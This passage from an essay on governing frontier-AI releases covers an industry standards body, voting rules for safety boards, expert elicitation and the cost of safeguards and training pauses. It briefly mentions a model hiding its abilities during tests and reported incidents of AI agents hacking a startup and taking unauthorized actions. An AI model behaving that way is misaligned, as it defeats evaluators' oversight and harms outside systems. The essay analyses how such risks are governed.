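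The essay doesn't specify the board's size, who would appoint its members or how they would vote. Fortune (2026) presumed that the AI companies would have seats as well. It also cited a Bloomberg report that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises FINRA, would oversee the new body. Hassabis wanted it running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

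His rivals liked at least part of this. Two days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outside scrutiny before release and a body that could limit access to models it considered too dangerous. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

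By late September, the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They had tentatively named the group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that a draft executive order for a version with federal oversight had failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

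Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that the White House told the three companies to find consensus in the industry before the government got involved. It's unclear how much agreement that requires. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should make sure its own products are safe, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). If every large developer must agree, Meta can keep the government out by continuing to disagree. JTC 21's definition of consensus has a similar weakness, but there the national bodies eventually vote.

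SAFA would write standards for testing before release and for reporting safety incidents, work out what the companies' voluntary promises mean in practice, and set qualifications for outside auditors. The planners disagree about whether SAFA should test models itself. Some think that CAISI, the government's testing centre, lacks the resources to examine frontier models thoroughly and that SAFA should run additional tests.

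Membership is also undecided. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report, the planners expect to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments. SAFA's standards might still apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear this would create a barrier to entry, because the three largest companies would be writing rules that smaller competitors have to follow.

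Asianet Newsable lists two AI advisers, Sriram Krishnan (Trump administration) and Arati Prabhakar (Biden administration), as possible chief executives of SAFA, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as a possible chair. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI, might become scientific advisers. Both know a great deal about testing models, but METR has an agreement to assess OpenAI, and Christiano recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. SAFA would need a rule about when people with such ties should sit out a decision.

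### Should developers write their own tests?

The obvious objection to SAFA is that companies would be choosing the tests for their own models. Suppose Alder's maker has a seat on the committee that chooses the hacking test. It might argue for using its own mock hospital network, which Alder already handles in a predictable way. It might also support a test that costs $20 million to run, because it can afford one and a smaller rival can't. The first test would be too weak and the second too expensive, but the company could give respectable technical reasons for either.

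Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself. Karpf points out that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, the company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had also asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that the leading developers could coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies asking for such exemptions and warned that such requests could look like "moat digging".

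Developers have to be involved, because they know their models best and nobody else can supply an unreleased one. Hassabis accepts that the first tests would come from consulting them. He wants SAFA eventually to write its own secret tests, so that developers can't tune their models to pass. But SAFA would have the most influence over the industry's habits in its first year or two, when it would depend most on the developers.

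FINRA is a less reassuring precedent for SAFA than for Hassabis's original plan. The SEC has to approve FINRA's rules, its board must have more public members than industry members, and most brokerage firms that deal with the public have to belong. FINRA can also fine or expel firms. SAFA would start without a government supervisor, and Stan notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers.

Without such powers, a good test may achieve little. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says that outside testers can find a model's flaws but can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. She would add measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find. Rubio-Licht argues that a developer that fails should have to fix the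 model or keep it off the market.

This seems right, and the duty to report would be the easiest part to start with. If SAFA published every failed test along with the developer's response, customers could refuse to buy the model even if SAFA couldn't stop its release. It could also publish how each member voted on a test, so readers would notice if Alder's maker always voted against the tests that Alder was likely to fail.

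In early December 2026, SAFA was still a plan as far as public reports show, with no announced launch, charter or voting rule. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had already signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and on 3 December they agreed on dates for carrying it out. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. SAFA is supposed to decide who is qualified to be an auditor, but the companies will probably have chosen theirs before SAFA can decide who qualifies.

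California might take the decision away from the companies. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reported that in November, experts advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and release. The state would also be able to order an emergency shutdown. One of SAFA's planned founders wants legislation too. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in the companies. If either proposal became law, SAFA could still write detailed test methods, which the government could then enforce.

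### Axon's ethics board votes 8 to 4

Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board of outside experts with no power over its products. In 2022, after more than a year of discussion, the board voted 8 to 4 to recommend that Axon not run a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers.

A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days after the shooting, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools. This plan went well beyond the trial the board had rejected. Nine board members resigned in protest. Axon had paused the project by the time their resignations became public.

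The vote alone didn't stop Smith, but it made the dispute much easier for outsiders to follow, because the members who resigned could say exactly what the board had recommended and by what margin. If the board had given Smith only a summary of its "range of views", he could have described that as partial support. Resigning put pressure on Axon, but the members could do it only once, and it left the company with hardly any outside advisers to object the next time.

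### How experts choose the flu vaccine

Few expert committees have track records as well measured as those that choose flu vaccine strains. Flu viruses mutate constantly and manufacturers need about six months to make enough vaccine, so the committees have to decide in February which viruses people in the northern hemisphere will probably catch the following winter. Alder's maker has the same problem with its classifier.

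The World Health Organization (WHO) makes the first choice of strains for the flu vaccine. Laboratories in more than 120 countries collect samples all year, and a small group of advisers from the leading laboratories agrees on a recommendation. The manufacturers don't take part in that decision. Each country then makes its own choice. In the United States, an advisory committee to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally meets in public and votes on each strain, usually in March.

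The committee's vote only advises the FDA. In 2025 the FDA cancelled the meeting and chose the same vaccine strains as the WHO. A country could therefore go without the vote and still get the same vaccine that year, but it would lose a public discussion in which a member with doubts could explain what was wrong with the choice.

Researchers measure the result every year. They test patients who see a doctor with a cough or similar symptoms, then compare how many had been vaccinated among those with flu and those without. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients with flu had been vaccinated, and 500 of 1,000 patients without it. The odds of having been vaccinated are 300 ÷ 700 ≈ 0.43 in the first group and 500 ÷ 500 = 1 in the second, so the estimated effectiveness is:

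1 − (0.43 ÷ 1) = 0.57, or 57%

In practice, researchers also adjust for age, health and other differences. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated effectiveness at 19% to 60% across the seasons from 2009–10 to 2019–20.

The 19% was for the 2014–15 season. The WHO made its recommendation in February 2014, and laboratories first detected a changed form of the H3N2 virus in late March, after production had begun. By the end of the season, the changed viruses made up more than 80% of the H3N2 samples that the CDC had examined in detail. The vaccine's estimated effectiveness against H3N2, which caused most of that season's illness, was about 6%, too low to distinguish from zero. The vaccine still worked reasonably well against influenza B.

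The committees chose a sensible strain given the evidence available in February, and the virus changed afterwards. In September, the WHO switched to a better-matched strain for the southern hemisphere's next vaccine, but it was too late to change the northern hemisphere's.

On 21 February 2019 the WHO announced its choice of every flu vaccine strain except H3N2. It postponed that choice to get more data, because the H3N2 viruses were changing quickly. It chose the H3N2 strain on 21 March, and the American committee voted the next day. The delay took four weeks out of a production period of about six months.

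Waiting doesn't seem to have improved the match much. Most of the H3N2 viruses in the United States the following winter belonged to a different genetic group from the chosen strain. Other types of flu dominated that season, so the mismatch did less damage than it might have, and the vaccine's overall effectiveness was 39%. One season can't show that the delay was a bad idea, because four more weeks of data might well help another time.

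The WHO's method of delaying is still worth copying. It chose the strains it was confident about, so manufacturers could start on those, and delayed only the doubtful one. Alder's reviewers could do the same by approving the identity checks in March and taking until April to choose the classifier, as long as the 12 weeks of work on the classifier could still be finished before the release.

### Where the flu comparison fails

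Through the WHO's network of laboratories, a doctor who swabs a patient in Thailand can help to reveal a new virus, but AI developers have no comparable system for collecting attempts to misuse their models. Each developer sees mainly its own customers' attempts, and only the ones its monitor catches. If the hospital gang tries three companies' models in a week, each company may see a few odd requests and none may recognise the plan.

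Safeguards also have no yearly effectiveness figure. The flu calculation compares people who got the vaccine with people who didn't. A developer usually gives every ordinary customer the same safeguards, so it has no unprotected group for comparison, and deliberately creating one could be dangerous. It can measure how many test attacks a classifier stops, but that is more like a laboratory result than a count of people who stayed healthy.

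Another difference is that criminals can read a developer's published framework and pick a danger the developer didn't test for. Flu evolves to escape people's immunity, but it can't use the WHO's announcement to do so. An AI committee therefore has a reason that the flu committees don't have to keep some details of its tests secret.

Finally, the flu committees find out within a year how well their choice worked, and they have decades of these results. A year without incidents wouldn't settle the disagreement among Alder's reviewers, so the company would have to produce some of the evidence itself. For example, it could ask each reviewer to predict how many of the red team's attacks will get past the monitor, then compare the predictions with the result.

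## Would a vote, a consensus or a single decision-maker choose better?

Suppose the company behind Alder knows from years of recorded verdicts that each of its seven reviewers is right 65% of the time about whether a model is safe to release. If the chief executive always follows one of them, the company makes the wrong decision 35% of the time. If the reviewers judge independently and the company follows the majority, it makes the wrong decision about 20% of the time.

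The French mathematician Condorcet worked out why in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, his theorem covers a choice between two options by majority vote. It assumes that the voters are competent, meaning each is right more often than not, and that they judge independently. The majority of seven is right if exactly four, five, six or seven members are right, and the chances of those results add up to:

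27% + 30% + 18% + 5% = 80%

If seven reviewers each have a 65% chance of being right, independently of one another, the probability that exactly four are right is about 27%. There are 35 ways to choose which four are right, and each has a probability of 0.65⁴ × 0.35³, or about 0.77%. A majority of 25 such reviewers would be right about 94% of the time.

The seven reviewers would still pass 20% of unsafe models. A company that finds this too risky can require all seven to approve a release. An unsafe model then gets through only if all seven are wrong, which happens 0.06% of the time (0.35⁷). But the company also holds back 95% of its safe models, because all seven reviewers are right about a safe model only 5% of the time (0.65⁷).

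The margin of a vote is useful too. Five of Alder's reviewers want another month and two want to release. If the company thought beforehand that Alder was as likely to be safe as unsafe, and all seven reviewers judged independently, the 5–2 split means there's an 86% chance that Alder is unsafe. At that probability, a chair would need a very good reason to side with the two who want to release.

All of this depends on reviewers being right more often than not. If a model hides its abilities during tests, the results might mislead nearly everyone. If each of seven reviewers is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 29% of the time, and adding more reviewers lowers that figure further.

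### Seven people reading one report

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Alder's reviewers probably all read the same test report, so if the mock hospital network was too easy to defend, all seven will tend to make the same mistake. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that competence and independence are fundamentally in tension. A good shared report makes each reviewer better informed but also makes their opinions more alike.

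Suppose that in half of all cases the seven follow the report, which is right 65% of the time, and in the other half they judge independently. The majority is then right 72.5% of the time (0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × 80%). Even a very large group would be right only 82.5% of the time, because in half of all cases it would still follow the report, even when the report is wrong.

| Approvals needed for release | Unsafe models released, independent | Safe models held back, independent | Unsafe models released, half shared | Safe models held back, half shared |
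|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One person decides | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 4 of 7 | 20% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| 5 of 7 | 6% | 47% | 20% | 41% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.9% | 77% | 18% | 56% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.06% | 95% | 18% | 65% |

Requiring unanimous approval nearly eliminates unsafe releases when reviewers are independent. When they share evidence, however, it lets through 18% of unsafe models, barely fewer than a rule of five out of seven, and holds back far more safe ones.

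A unanimous vote for release can be weaker evidence that the model is safe than a divided one. If the reviewers vote 6–1 for release, they must have judged independently, and there's a 96% chance that the model is safe. If they vote 7–0, they have probably all followed the report, and the chance is only 67%, about the same as after a 4–3 vote.

The paper *When Consensus Acquits* makes a similar argument about judges who may have been captured, for instance by bribery. An honest court and a captured one are hardest to tell apart when all the judges agree, so the best rule is to acquit a defendant whom every judge votes to convict. The Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, had such a rule. An AI company shouldn't cancel a release because everyone approves of it, but its leaders should ask how many of the seven looked at anything besides the summary.

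The company can easily make its reviewers more independent. It could have two of them read the raw test logs, send another two to talk to the red team, and collect everyone's written verdict before the group meets. That would probably help more than adding seven more reviewers who read the same report.

### Why a reviewer might vote against her own evidence

The figures above assume that reviewers vote for what they believe. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed that a unanimity rule can give jurors a reason to vote against what they believe.

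Suppose release requires all seven votes and one reviewer's own tests suggest that Alder is unsafe. Her vote matters only if the other six approve, since otherwise the release fails anyway. If those six vote honestly, there are six pieces of evidence that Alder is safe and only hers against. Hers cancels one of the six, so starting from even odds, the odds that Alder is safe are:

(0.65 ÷ 0.35)⁵ ≈ 22 to 1

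She should therefore approve the release despite her own tests. But the other six can reason the same way, and if they do, their approval is much weaker evidence than she assumed.

In the model, if all reviewers take this into account and consider both kinds of mistake equally bad, a reviewer with worrying evidence still approves the release about 71% of the time. The group then releases 23% of unsafe AI models and holds back 53% of safe ones, which is worse on both counts than a simple majority. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also found that a larger jury may convict more innocent people. With the figures here, the share of unsafe AI models released rises towards 26% as the group grows.

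The effect is much smaller when reviewers fear one mistake more than the other. If they consider an unsafe release nine times as bad as a needless delay, they release only 0.3% of unsafe models. This is still nearly five times the rate with honest voting, but companies would be more likely to complain that the group holds back 92% of safe models.

The result also depends on fairly unrealistic assumptions: the reviewers share the same goals, each has a private piece of evidence, they vote once without talking first, and they all calculate correctly. In practice the worried reviewer would tell the others what she'd found. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds discussion and a possible mistrial to the model, and argues that unanimity then works well. For Alder, the equivalent of a mistrial would be another round of tests.

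Real people vote strategically to some extent. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), researchers gave groups of three or six people a problem like a jury's. Under a unanimity rule, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. The theory explained these individual votes well but predicted the groups' decisions less well.

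Reviewers may not share all their evidence even when discussion is allowed. Chen (2002) reports in *Judging the Jury Vote* that Feddersen thinks unanimity promotes discussion less well than some people had assumed. A reviewer who knows that her vote alone will stop a launch may also come under pressure from colleagues, which the mathematics does not account for. Asking for written verdicts before the discussion would help with this too, because leadership could see if she had changed her mind and ask why.

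### When a majority accepts the reasons but rejects the conclusion

A group can also contradict itself even if everyone votes honestly and reasons well. Suppose three reviewers agree that Alder is ready only if its threat model is complete and its safeguards work. They vote as follows:

| Reviewer | Is the threat model complete? | Do the safeguards work? | Release Alder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
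| Red-team leader | Yes | No | No |
| Hospital security specialist | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each reviewer is consistent, but a majority believes each condition holds, and a majority still opposes the release. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It matters because a chair can get either result by choosing the question. Alder is released if the chair asks about the two conditions separately, but not if the chair asks only about release.

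Voting on the conclusion is more cautious than voting on the reasons. Suppose three reviewers are each right 65% of the time on each question, independently of the others. If the threat model is complete but the safeguards don't work, they release the model 20% of the time when they vote on the reasons and 13% of the time when they vote on the conclusion. If the threat model is complete and the safeguards work, they hold the model back 48% of the time when they vote on the reasons and 62% of the time when they vote on the conclusion.

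A company should therefore decide which vote counts before anyone knows the results. For a dangerous model, the vote on release seems better, but the company should also record the reasons. The record for Alder would show that the two opponents object for different reasons. The red-team leader wants a better monitor, and the hospital specialist has thought of an attack that nobody else had considered. If the company repairs the monitor but does not address the attack, it still has only two votes for release.

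### Asking for estimates instead of votes

A yes-or-no vote discards a lot of information. A reviewer who thinks there's a 2% chance of disaster and one who thinks there's a 45% chance might both vote yes. Structured elicitation methods instead collect experts' estimates and their reasons, so that the loudest or most senior person doesn't dominate.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the best-known method, Delphi, in the 1950s. Experts receive the same background material and send in estimates with written reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, including the arguments for unusually high or low estimates, and the experts revise their own. They repeat this until the estimates settle. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) note in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round study typically takes three to four months. If Alder's maker started one on the day it ordered its 12-week classifier,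 the classifier would probably be ready first.

A variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) needs only two rounds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how it works for AI risks:

1. Each expert studies the evidence and makes a private estimate with written reasons.
2. The group discusses the main disagreements.
3. Each expert makes a second estimate, which can be the same as the first.
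4. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

The experts don't have to agree at any stage. For each question, they also give the lowest and highest plausible values and say how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. This is supposed to reduce overconfidence.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried IDEA on a question close to Alder's. They asked experts how likely a cybercrime group would be to create working malware with a language model's help. The experts were to assume a 25% chance without a model. For each of five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty, they then estimated the chance if that were the hardest puzzle the model could solve. Of 20 experts invited, seven gave estimates throughout the two-hour online workshop. They spent 15 minutes on each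 puzzle, including five minutes of discussion in two separate groups. The organisers later excluded two of them, who had misunderstood the question.

The experts put the chance of success at about 30–35% for models of the time, but their estimates varied much more for models that could solve the hardest puzzles.

A larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), followed in December. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. Each had to make 50 estimates per round about a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, with a range and reasons for every one. The process takes weeks or months. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The report recommends against using its exact numbers to make decisions for now.

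Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance if organisations carried on as usual. With practical precautions, they still gave five risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, more than a 10% chance.

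A panel like this can help a developer decide which dangers to test for, but it can't tell Alder's reviewers whether Alder is safe. Saeri and colleagues point out that their figures summarise what experts believe and aren't measured frequencies. Two experts who both answer 10% may be imagining different disasters, because a $100 billion loss and a million deaths count equally.

### What an average hides

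In the malware workshop, the hardest puzzle had taken the fastest human team five and a half hours. Three experts in one group estimated the criminals' chance of success with a model that could solve it at 70%, 70% and 75%. Two experts in the other group both estimated 38%. The average of the five estimates is 58%, which nobody in the workshop believed.

The two groups disagreed about what the puzzles show. The higher group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them greatly. The lower group thought that real malware development is messier than an isolated puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. A company that saw only the 58% might argue about whether it was too high. If it saw the reasons, it could find out which group was right by running an *uplift study*, in which some people attempt a realistic task with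 the model's help and others attempt it without.

Discussion can also create agreement without adding evidence. On the easiest puzzle, an expert in the lower group began at 75%. After the five-minute discussion, the expert dropped to 30%, close to the 25.5% that both colleagues had given. The discussion may have cleared up a misunderstanding, or the expert may have given in. In both cases, the final estimates don't show how much the group had differed.

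Longer discussion doesn't always lead people to agree. In a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity, 170 people made forecasts, discussed them, first with others of their own type, and revised them. About half were *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of predicting events, and the rest were subject experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the two groups still disagreed substantially about biological catastrophes.

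The experts' own confidence is a poor guide to whom to believe. In the ransomware study, experts whose estimates were far from the group's average should arguably have been less certain. Some gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the average, but others hardly did (the correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8). One expert's estimate for an attacker with AI was three times lower than the starting figure for an attacker without it.

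Lorenz and Fritz replace all the experts with language models, which is faster and cheaper. They gave five copies of a model different roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer, and had them go through the Delphi rounds. On three hacking benchmarks, the best models' average predictions of success rates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. On the malware question, GPT-5.1's panel differed from the higher human group by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6.

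The simulated experts agreed too easily. On the ransomware questions, different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, but by only 0.5 after they had seen a summary. The same role on two different models still differed by 4.4 points, which suggests that the opinions of five roles on one model are not fully independent. Lorenz and Fritz recommend the first-round spread and the disagreement between models as better signs of uncertainty.

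Alder's maker could use this method to get a rough estimate in a day, especially if it used models from several companies. Relying on Alder itself, or on a closely related model that might share its blind spots, would be unwise. Human forecasters could also replace some of the specialists, though according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), it's still unclear whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a model helps with a particular step of a cyberattack.

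### How to design a review board

Most of these findings concern the quality of advice, but a review board also needs rules about what happens to that advice. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) set out the options for AI companies, from who appoints the members to how they vote. They don't recommend a single design because so much depends on the company. They warn that if a board requires too large a majority, or too many members present, it may be unable to make some decisions, which could bias it towards inaction.

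A board's failure to agree is more dangerous when the model is released by default. Suppose a board of seven independent reviewers needs five votes to approve a release. It lets through 6% of unsafe models. If it instead needs five votes to stop a release, it lets through 47% with the same members and evidence. A company could call either arrangement a "five-vote safety board", so the first thing to check in a board's rules is whether a model is released when the board can't agree.

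The number of votes needed for approval can also depend on how many members attend. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, decides by a majority of the members present. If Alder's board did this and only four of its seven members attended, three could approve the release. It would be safer to require four approvals regardless of attendance and let absent members vote online.

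Schuett and colleagues also want boards to be able to call urgent meetings without waiting for the company to ask. Meta's board normally needs eight weeks' notice to meet in person but only two days' to meet remotely. The median leading AI model stays in first place for about seven weeks, less than the notice for an in-person meeting, so a safety board should plan to meet remotely.

A company can make a board's decisions binding by setting the board up as a separate organisation and signing a contract with it. The contract could let the company's directors overrule the board only by a majority at least as large as the board's. Even then, the board can't physically prevent a release, and the worst the company faces legally is liability for breach of contract. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to refuse to give a board this much power. An internal board gets information more easily,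 but senior managers can disband it.

Other rules protect board members who give unwelcome advice. The company shouldn't be able to remove them for their decisions, and it could pay for the board several years in advance through a trust. The board could also be a contact point for whistleblowers, so that an engineer who has found a serious flaw can report it there if the head of research threatens to fire them.

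Ethics boards usually have about 10 to 20 members, but people in groups of more than five tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion, which is why the malware workshop kept its groups small. A large board could discuss a model in several small groups and then vote together. If the groups reached different conclusions, as they did in the workshop, the board would know what to examine next.

### Which rule fits which decision?

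When a mistaken release could do irreversible harm, requiring approval from five of seven reviewers looks better than requiring unanimity. If the reviewers share some of their evidence, the five-vote rule releases nearly as few unsafe models and holds back many fewer safe ones. It also puts less pressure on a single objector. Requiring six votes might make sense before publishing a model's weights, which nobody can take back, provided that the reviewers have separate evidence. How many safe models a company should be willing to delay depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

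A short deadline is a weaker reason to choose a single decision-maker than it seems, because a group can also decide quickly. The experts in the malware workshop took only 15 minutes to read about a puzzle, estimate, discuss and estimate again. That was too short for careful work, and the organisers listed it as a limitation. But Alder's reviewers already know the model, so they could send in written verdicts in an afternoon. Delphi studies take months largely because the organisers have to recruit busy people and ask them many questions, and a standing body already has its members.

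One person should still be able to act alone when waiting is dangerous, for example to cut off a model that is attacking an outside computer. The group can then decide within a few days whether to restart it. The company can nearly always delay a release until it has the afternoon's verdicts.

Majority voting works worst when one member knows far more than the others. Suppose the hospital security specialist is right 95% of the time about attacks on hospitals, and the other six are right 55% of the time. The majority is right only 73% of the time, so the company would do better to follow the specialist alone. If she says Alder is unsafe and all six disagree, the odds are still almost 6 to 1 that she's right.

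But the company can't defer to everyone who claims to be the specialist. If any of seven ordinary reviewers can veto a release, the company is requiring unanimity again, which holds back 95% of safe models. Reviewers' past predictions are the best evidence of who deserves extra weight, but a new board won't have any past predictions to use.

Until it does, a lone objector should be able to have her concern tested, but not to veto the decision. Alder's specialist could describe the attack she's worried about and say what result would change her mind, and the red team would get a week to try it on the mock hospital. If the attack works, others will probably come to agree with her. If it fails, they can outvote her, and the company will have one more of her predictions on record the next time she objects.

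## What does a wrong choice cost, and how much caution does that justify?

Alder's reviewers could agree on a voting rule and on all the evidence and still disagree about whether to order the account monitor. One might want it if there's a 3% chance that the hospital gang attacks, while another might want it only if the chance is at least 30%. The right threshold depends on how bad it would be to order the monitor when no attack comes, compared with going without it when one does.

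Call the probability that the company needs a safeguard *p*. *U* is the loss if the company needs the safeguard and doesn't have it (under-protection), and *O* is the cost if it has the safeguard and doesn't need it (over-protection). Leaving the safeguard out has an expected loss of p × U, and including it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × O. The company should therefore include it when p × U is larger than (1 − p) × O, which is the same as:

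p > O ÷ (O + U)

Suppose an unnecessary monitor would cost $10 million and a missing one would cost $500 million. The monitor is then justified if the chance of an attack is above 10 ÷ 510, or about 2%. If the company first releases Alder only to a few hundred vetted customers, an attack would probably do much less damage. If a missing monitor would then cost $50 million, the cut-off rises to 10 ÷ 60, or about 17%.

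A monitor costs money even when the company needs it, so U is the damage the monitor would prevent minus the monitor's cost. A less effective safeguard has a smaller U and a higher cut-off. If an attack would do $510 million of damage and the monitor stops every attack, U is the $500 million used above. If the monitor stops only half of them, it prevents $255 million of damage on average, U falls to $245 million, and the cut-off doubles to about 4%.

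### Deciding before the evidence is in

In April, the company knows little about p. Suppose its staff estimate p at 10% and can test a partly trained copy of Alder in May. The test flags 80% of the models that will need the monitor and mistakenly flags 20% of those that won't. If it flags Alder, p rises to 31%, and if it doesn't, p falls to 2.7%.

For a general release, both results are above the 2% cut-off, so the company would want the monitor whatever the test showed and has no reason to wait for the result. For the limited release, the cut-off is 17%, and the company would want the monitor only if the test flagged Alder. More evidence is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision, and when the possible harm is very large, only a very good test could change it.

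Waiting also costs more when a safeguard takes a long time to build. Alder's misuse classifier takes 12 weeks, so the company has to choose it by 5 April to release on 28 June. If it waits for the final test scores on 7 June and then finds it needs the classifier, the release slips by nine weeks, to 30 August. If building the classifier costs $3 million and each week of delay costs $5 million, the delay costs $45 million. That figure replaces U, so the cut-off is 3 ÷ 48, or about 6%. With p at 10%, the company should order the classifier in April.

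This assumes the company's leaders would delay the release. If they would release Alder without the classifier instead, the potential loss is $500 million again, and the company should order the classifier at any probability above 0.6%. A company that doubts whether it would delay has more reason to start early.

The company can also build a safeguard without committing to use it. The $3 million pays only for building the classifier, which won't refuse any honest customers until the company switches it on. The company can order the classifier in April on thin evidence and decide in June, with better evidence, how strict to make it.

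### What safeguards and pauses have cost so far

The clearest published figure for O is OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20% extra computing power for monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described this as dedicating a fifth of a computing cluster to monitoring, which is slightly too high. If the models use 100 chips, monitoring needs 20 more, which is a sixth of the total, or less if OpenAI doesn't monitor everything on the cluster. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Register that the company wouldn't pass the cost directly to customers.

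Monitoring takes up staff time too. When OpenAI's system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The cost rule supports this, because pausing one training run for a few hours does far less harm than letting a model break into another company's computers. But any false alarm that takes more than 30 minutes to resolve still interrupts work.

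The companies have published how long their pauses lasted, but not how much money they cost. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August it was still holding back its largest planned run. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said researchers couldn't proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. The Chinese news site IT Home reported that another pause, after an incident on 20 September, lasted 11 days.

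Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and moved pre-training researchers to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. If the 150 engineers were away for eight weeks, Anthropic gave up about 23 engineer-years of product work.

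On 30 November, Anthropic announced a further delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company pushed back training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks and might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, into safety and security work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the step instead as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Delaying training also delays everything that depends on the new model, including the company's own research, whereas a company that delays only general release can still use the model internally and sell it to selected partners.

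Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after it announced a six-week delay. This is weak evidence that investors like delays, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend. The rise does suggest that a company can announce such a delay without its shareholders panicking.

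A week's delay also costs less than a week's revenue if customers buy later. Engineers who move to security still do useful work, and the company can reuse a good monitor on its next model. But a developer's accounts leave out most of the burden that safeguards place on its customers. Anthropic researchers who tested classifiers against misuse in early 2025 found that the refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million requests, nearly all of them presumably affecting honest people.

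A refusal makes most of those people spend a minute rewording the question, but it could lead a hospital's security team to leave a serious flaw unrepaired. This part of O is especially hard to count, because if a criminal later exploits the flaw, people will record it as an attack rather than as harm caused by the safeguard.

### Putting figures on the harm and its probability

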